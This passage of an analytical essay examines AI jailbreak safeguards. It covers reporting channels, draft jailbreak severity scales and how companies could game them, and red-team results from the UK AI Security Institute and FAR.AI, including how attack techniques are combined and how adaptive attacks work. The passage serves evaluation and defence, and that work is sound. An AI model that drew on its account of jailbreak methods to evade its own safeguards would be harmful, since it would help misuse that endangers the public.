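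The timing supports them, since Anthropic needed to show officials that it took cyber jailbreaks seriously and nothing comparable had happened over biology. However, the severity of the danger could also explain why the CBRN programme is closed. When a researcher describes a way to find software flaws, defenders can look for the same flaws and fix them. There is no equivalent repair for a nerve agent, so openness helps defenders much less. Security researchers also have decades of practice coordinating publication with companies, which made an open cyber channel easier to set up.

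The danger of biological weapons is a reason to keep a jailbreak secret, but not to make it hard to report privately. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks related to biological threats on social media and other public forums. Read literally, that offer covers someone who sees a leaked jailbreak, but not someone who discovers one and wants to keep it from leaking. Anthropic could accept private reports from everyone and still control what the people reporting publish.

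Payment complicates the comparison, because Anthropic has paid for CBRN jailbreaks since well before the Fable 5 affair, while its cyber channel is unpaid. Outside pressure may have made Anthropic more open about cyber jailbreaks, but the company had already chosen to spend money on finding CBRN ones. If it now opened a private CBRN channel to all researchers without an incident forcing it to, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's explanation would look weaker.

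### A scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether a narrow jailbreak was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure severity. Security companies already grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar scoring system because nobody will ever fix them all, so companies have to decide which to deal with first.

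Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score a jailbreak on

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

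They add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Because jailbreaks are scored against what existing tools can do, a jailbreak's score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

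In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar to Anthropic's. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then. The draft also covers only cyberattacks. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

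Two hypothetical jailbreaks illustrate how it works. The first is narrow and gets a model to attack one outdated version of a web-shop program slightly better than existing tools can. Somebody has posted it on X. The second is universal and removes nearly all of the model's cyber safeguards, but it takes some skill to use, and only a specialist with a large computing budget has found it.

| Component | Narrow, public jailbreak | Universal, private jailbreak |
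|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1: slightly better than existing tools | 3: close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | 0: works on one target | 3: works for unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | 2: needs little skill | 1: needs a fairly skilled user |
| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: very expensive to find |
| Sum | 6 | 7 |

The 1s and 2s are rough judgements, and others might reasonably score differently. The sums are nearly equal even though the second jailbreak is far more dangerous if misused. The Forum's draft limits this problem by treating capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score. The narrow jailbreak's 1 for capability gain should therefore keep its final rating down, however many people have seen it.

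A company that followed such a scale would give its engineers the universal jailbreak first. Without the scale, it might well start with the jailbreak on X, because journalists were asking about it. A screenshot of a chatbot being rude would show no capability gain, so it would go to the ordinary content team. Officials could use the scale too. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on a scale before June, they would at least have had to argue about specific scores.

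### Ways to game the scale

Whoever grades a jailbreak also chooses how to test it. Anthropic judged the Amazon jailbreak on code whose flaws weaker models could also find, so the jailbreak would probably have scored 0 on the scale Anthropic published a few weeks later. The same technique might have scored much higher on harder code. A company shouldn't be the only one choosing the test, even if 0 is the right score.

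The comparison with existing tools raises another problem, because those tools include other companies' models. If a competitor releases a model that can write the same attacks and has almost no safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-guarded model gives attackers nothing new, so its score falls to 0. That score accurately measures added risk. But if every company uses the least careful company's model as its baseline, they can all report fewer serious jailbreaks while the public becomes less safe. The Forum stresses that a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that companies should ignore it.

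On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique also gets 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense if nobody else knows about it, but another person may have found it and said nothing. The rule also lowers the score when a researcher behaves responsibly, so a researcher who thought the company was too slow could raise the score by publishing, which the company should want to discourage. The Forum seems to have done better here, since its lowest score for discovery depends on how much money, access or equipment an attacker needs.

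Companies could also report only the category that looks best. A company could truthfully claim "no critical jailbreaks" whether its model had none of any kind or fifty that fell just short of critical. To make the scale useful to outsiders, companies would have to publish how many jailbreaks they found at each level and how long the repairs took, and let someone else check a sample of the scores.

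### Whether reporting follows pressure or severity

Anthropic's open cyber channel and the severity scale both came after the government intervened over Fable 5, which fits the prediction that companies' efforts follow outside pressure. Developers still have no shared scale for CBRN jailbreaks, although a single successful one could do more harm than a cyber jailbreak. But the two companies that pay for jailbreaks focused on biological and other weapons when hardly any customers were asking them to. As with the classifiers, the prediction fits better if outside pressure includes the concerns of officials and specialists.

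If the visible-fix thesis is right, companies also won't protect against misuse that nobody outside the company checks for. The bounties are mostly limited to subjects that government testers examine, and a researcher who can reliably get a chatbot to produce fraud schemes is unlikely to be paid. But a company that cared only about severity would probably limit its bounties in the same way.

Comparing companies is more informative because outsiders have assessed all of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has graded developers' safety practices since 2024. In its summer 2026 index, Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and xAI a D-, but neither had opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks by August. Google got the same C+ as OpenAI and Anthropic, although its bounty program doesn't accept jailbreak reports.

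FAR.AI's tests that July showed a sharper difference between the companies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave counted the reporting channels less than a week after those results were published, which was too soon to show how Google and xAI respond to a clear measurement. The older grades suggest that a poor grade has little effect when the company can keep selling its model as before.

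## What independent attackers have found

Most of the evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers work comes from tests the companies ran or commissioned. Outsiders have attacked the same kinds of safeguards, with different results. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak of either. These results are compatible because the institute's experts adapt their attacks until one works, while FAR.AI used a fixed set built mostly from well-known tricks.

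### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute judges a safeguard mainly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in about ten minutes, using a publicly known attack to get answers to biological misuse requests. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, some 40 times longer, and required a new technique. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

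The seven hours that the institute's specialists needed may understate the protection against a group with months to spare. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. The specialists were also working with the companies, so they presumably didn't have to worry about losing their accounts, as a real attacker who kept asking about pathogens would.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". His team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so an hour of its work probably achieves more now than it did two years ago. That makes the seven hours more impressive, but also hard to compare with later figures.

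The later figures are mostly for cybersecurity. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing up to the model's launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

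Claude Fable 5 may be an exception to the institute's record. Anthropic says none of its testers found a universal jailbreak before launch, though they might have succeeded with more time.

The six-hour cyber jailbreak in 2026 and the earlier seven-hour biology test covered different subjects, and the attackers' tools had changed, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had become weaker. But GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards clearly fell far short of another 40-fold gain, which would have taken an expert about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to defeat.

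Academic defences have a similar record. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had broken 12 published defences.

### Strong in some places, weak in others

Davies's team needed five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harms, so a single time for the whole model can be misleading. When the team attacked the latest models from different providers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. General capability is a poor predictor of which models will resist attack (an R² of 0.097 in the UK AI Security Institute's competition data). The institute also found that, even within one subject, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

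The institute gives a practical reason for the difference between subjects. If a subject has few harmless uses, a classifier can block it without annoying many people. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to disperse a nerve agent, but a scam email can look much like ordinary marketing. So a company might guard against biological misuse better than fraud simply because doing so blocks fewer harmless requests.

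In July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a simple prompt produced graphic sexual and violent images on Grok, as it already had on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The prompt never explicitly asked for such images. That month, every attack FAR.AI tried on weapons and hacking failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A test of known tricks

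*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested whether companies had defended their models against widely available tricks. The researchers gathered 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and built software to combine them. They adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording. The test therefore gives some idea of what still works after a company blocks only the published prompts.

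The techniques allow over 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They ran the same 1,500 attacks against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in a domain if it passed three rounds. It had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of the domain's full set of 72. An attack worked on a request only if the answer was relevant and practically useful and included at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

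| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Google's and xAI's models did worst against the hand-built attacks. On Grok, 77 per cent of these attacks were universal in at least one domain, as were 46 per cent on Gemini, although the red-teamer hadn't tailored them to any model. An attacker interested only in hacking could find a universal jailbreak of Grok for about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

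Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had also withstood every attack two weeks earlier, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results don't depend on a single version. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, but this is an inference because they could only attack the models from outside, and the four companies differ in other ways. Still, the results are the best outside evidence that systemic safeguards stop attacks that other approaches let through. They fit the institute's view that investment matters more than capability.

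Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, has studied attacks of this kind for a decade. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him about the leaderboard, describes him as having been fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently.

### Why a perfect score is only a floor

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that neither these jailbreaks nor easily found combinations of them reliably produce practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can do this with defences that competitors have described publicly and already use, so a company that falls short has left known weaknesses open. Meeting the standard shows only that a company can stop fairly simple attacks.

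Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. One of the methods they left out is an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. This largely explains how GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could pass FAR.AI's test when the institute had jailbroken both. (The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards in between, and the institute had extensive inside access to GPT-5.6.)

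The $14,200 figure is easy to misread. If a share p of all random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 attempts would be

(1 − p)^1000

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so up to three in every 1,000 random attacks could be universal and FAR.AI might still have found none. This kind of reasoning gives a lower bound on the cost, but only for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. An expert who charged a hypothetical $200 an hour and took six hours would cost $1,200. Few people have the institute's experience and access, but a skilled attacker might well spend less than $14,200.

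When Timm and colleagues compared FAR.AI's automated grader with people's judgements of 600 answers, they also found that it missed 23.6 per cent of the successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, one that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent and wouldn't count as universal. Grok and Gemini are therefore probably weaker than their totals suggest, and the two zeros don't rule out an attack that worked on most requests. However, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks they counted may be of little use to a poisoner.

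The leaderboard also ignores false positives, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after the Amazon repair and before Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, when the model was unusually strict. The result therefore doesn't show whether a later version that blocks far fewer requests would do as well.

FAR.AI isn't wholly independent of the companies it ranks, because it also tests models for many developers before release. Developers that received its findings have had a chance to train against the techniques FAR.AI uses most, which could raise their scores even if no one acted in bad faith. FAR.AI lets other established researchers and government bodies request the unredacted report, so they can look for this bias.

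### When attackers can go elsewhere

FAR.AI argues in its launch post that safety depends heavily on the weakest models an attacker can reach. Suppose finding a jailbreak cost $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and $14,200 for Claude, and all three could give equally good help with a poison. An attacker who knew these costs would choose Grok. If Anthropic raised the cost of jailbreaking Claude to $100,000, the attacker would still pay $58 to jailbreak Grok. If xAI raised the cost of jailbreaking Grok to $14,200, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $278.

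Even if Google also caught up, the problem of open-weight models would remain. Any user can cheaply remove their guardrails, and developers can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. In some experiments, researchers have removed dangerous material from the training data, but the institute says it is still unclear how well this works in practice.

Few attackers will make such a careful comparison. Some will give up after the first refusal, and others will get caught while trying several companies' models. But a safeguard is most useful when the model it protects can do something that less protected models can't. The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was about whether this was true of Fable 5.

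This advantage doesn't last. The institute's report, using outside data from 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a well-protected model gained a dangerous new ability in January, an open model might have it between May and September. The institute argues that strong safeguards are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available.

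A delay of a few months could be very useful in cybersecurity, because software companies can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is probably worth less in biology, where developing a vaccine or improving hospital defences often takes longer. The delay also shrinks if one of the leading closed models has the ability and can be jailbroken for $58.

The toy model becomes more complicated if attackers can switch to a competitor. With H at 100, C at 20 and s at 0.3, a company invests because it would spend 20 to save 30. If 80 per cent of attackers switch, the safeguard prevents harm worth only 20, so society gains nothing overall. The company still saves 30 in fines and lost customers because the attackers misuse someone else's model. A company that wanted only to avoid blame would therefore still invest, but one that cared only about harm would have no reason to prefer the safeguard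 to patching. Competitors with weak safeguards may thus do more to discourage investment by conscientious companies than by selfish ones.

### Competing for a better score

FAR.AI hopes its leaderboard will turn security into "a race worth winning". Until now, developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't help a customer choose between companies. A public price for each model partly solves the problem Anderson described, that buyers can't tell strong security from weak. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require suppliers to meet the Minimal Standard, which would give companies a direct commercial reason to improve.

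In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in something an AI system reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on it. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Argon and 2.5 per cent against Carbon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

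An older Google model had done badly on misuse only five months earlier, and Google may have improved both kinds of protection since then. But prompt injection harms customers by letting attackers hijack their AI agents, so customers have good reason to ask about it, whereas a bioweapons jailbreak mostly harms strangers. If companies compete on what their customers care about, a ranking of prompt injection defences will probably influence companies more than a ranking of misuse safeguards.

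The main objection to public rankings is that companies will train for the test. FAR.AI makes this fairly easy and to some extent encourages it. Timm and colleagues note that developers could use the same approach to generate millions of jailbreaks and improve their safeguards. A guard model trained on all of them would be a large-scale version of rapid response and would stop many amateurs, but it might do little against an unfamiliar technique, as Sangfor found with its own guard.

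According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that models can score well on predictable or leaked tests without being safer. The company recommended new and varied test data, and simulated users who respond to the model's answers. FAR.AI's first leaderboard, on which Anthropic's model got a perfect score, used single messages with, at most, scripted follow-ups, so Anthropic's criticism applies to it.

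Test designers can make training for the test less rewarding. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another public ranking, keeps some prompts private. It also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and publishes how often a model refuses the harmless version, so a company can't hide that its model blocks too much. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to revise its standard, but its leaderboard would be more informative if it also counted harmless requests blocked by mistake.

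Adaptive attacks would be the best check on whether companies were training their models just to pass the test. If a future Grok went from 385 universal jailbreaks to none, but the institute's experts still needed only ten minutes to break it, xAI would have learned to block FAR.AI's attacks and little else. If the experts needed ten hours, the ranking would have encouraged a real improvement.

### Does protection stop where outsiders stop checking?

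The second prediction was that companies would protect their models only where outsiders check. The gap between five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harms does not confirm this. Government testers pay close attention to biological weapons, but these weapons are also more dangerous and blocking them has fewer drawbacks, which would explain the gap just as well.

Grok provides somewhat better support. The red-teamer found ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 but none of Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A company that cared only about severity would presumably have reduced jailbreaks for nerve agents and explosives too. xAI may have concentrated on the subject outsiders watch most closely, although the biological improvement could be a side effect of other training.

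The results for Anthropic and OpenAI fit the prediction less well. Developers in general have put most of their effort into biology and cybersecurity, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks in all five domains FAR.AI tested. Mindgard got graphic images from ChatGPT with a simple prompt, which also counts against the prediction, because users and journalists notice such images much sooner than weak protection against explosives. The Mindgard example is limited evidence, though, since it involves a single technique and it's hard to draw a clear line around acceptable images.

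Evidence from xAI gives the prediction some support, but severity and cost explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices at least as well. The most useful evidence would come from a severe danger that outsiders had ignored, but the public tests cover only dangers that outsiders already worry about.

### Announced tests and outside attacks

The fourth prediction is that safeguards will do better in announced tests than against independent attackers. Anthropic's two-stage classifier fits this prediction, because bounty participants found no universal jailbreak but outside experts did. FAR.AI's results point the other way. It had no obligation to report favorable results and published under its own name, yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did very well.

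The institute's successes don't support the prediction. Its testers had more access to GPT-5.6 than an ordinary attacker would, and a gap supports the visible-fix thesis only if the two groups had similar time and access. OpenAI also reported the institute's jailbreaks in its own system card, which would be odd if it only wanted its safeguards to look strong.

Whether an attack is fixed or adaptive seems to matter more than who carries it out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards do very well against fixed lists of attacks and much less well against experts who keep trying. A company could make its safeguards look better by publishing only its results from fixed lists, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also published some of their failures against human attackers.

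The prediction would be easier to test if the institute published its attack times for named models. It deliberately avoided comparing particular developers in its 2025 report, so readers can't match the ten-minute and seven-hour systems with their makers' claims about them.
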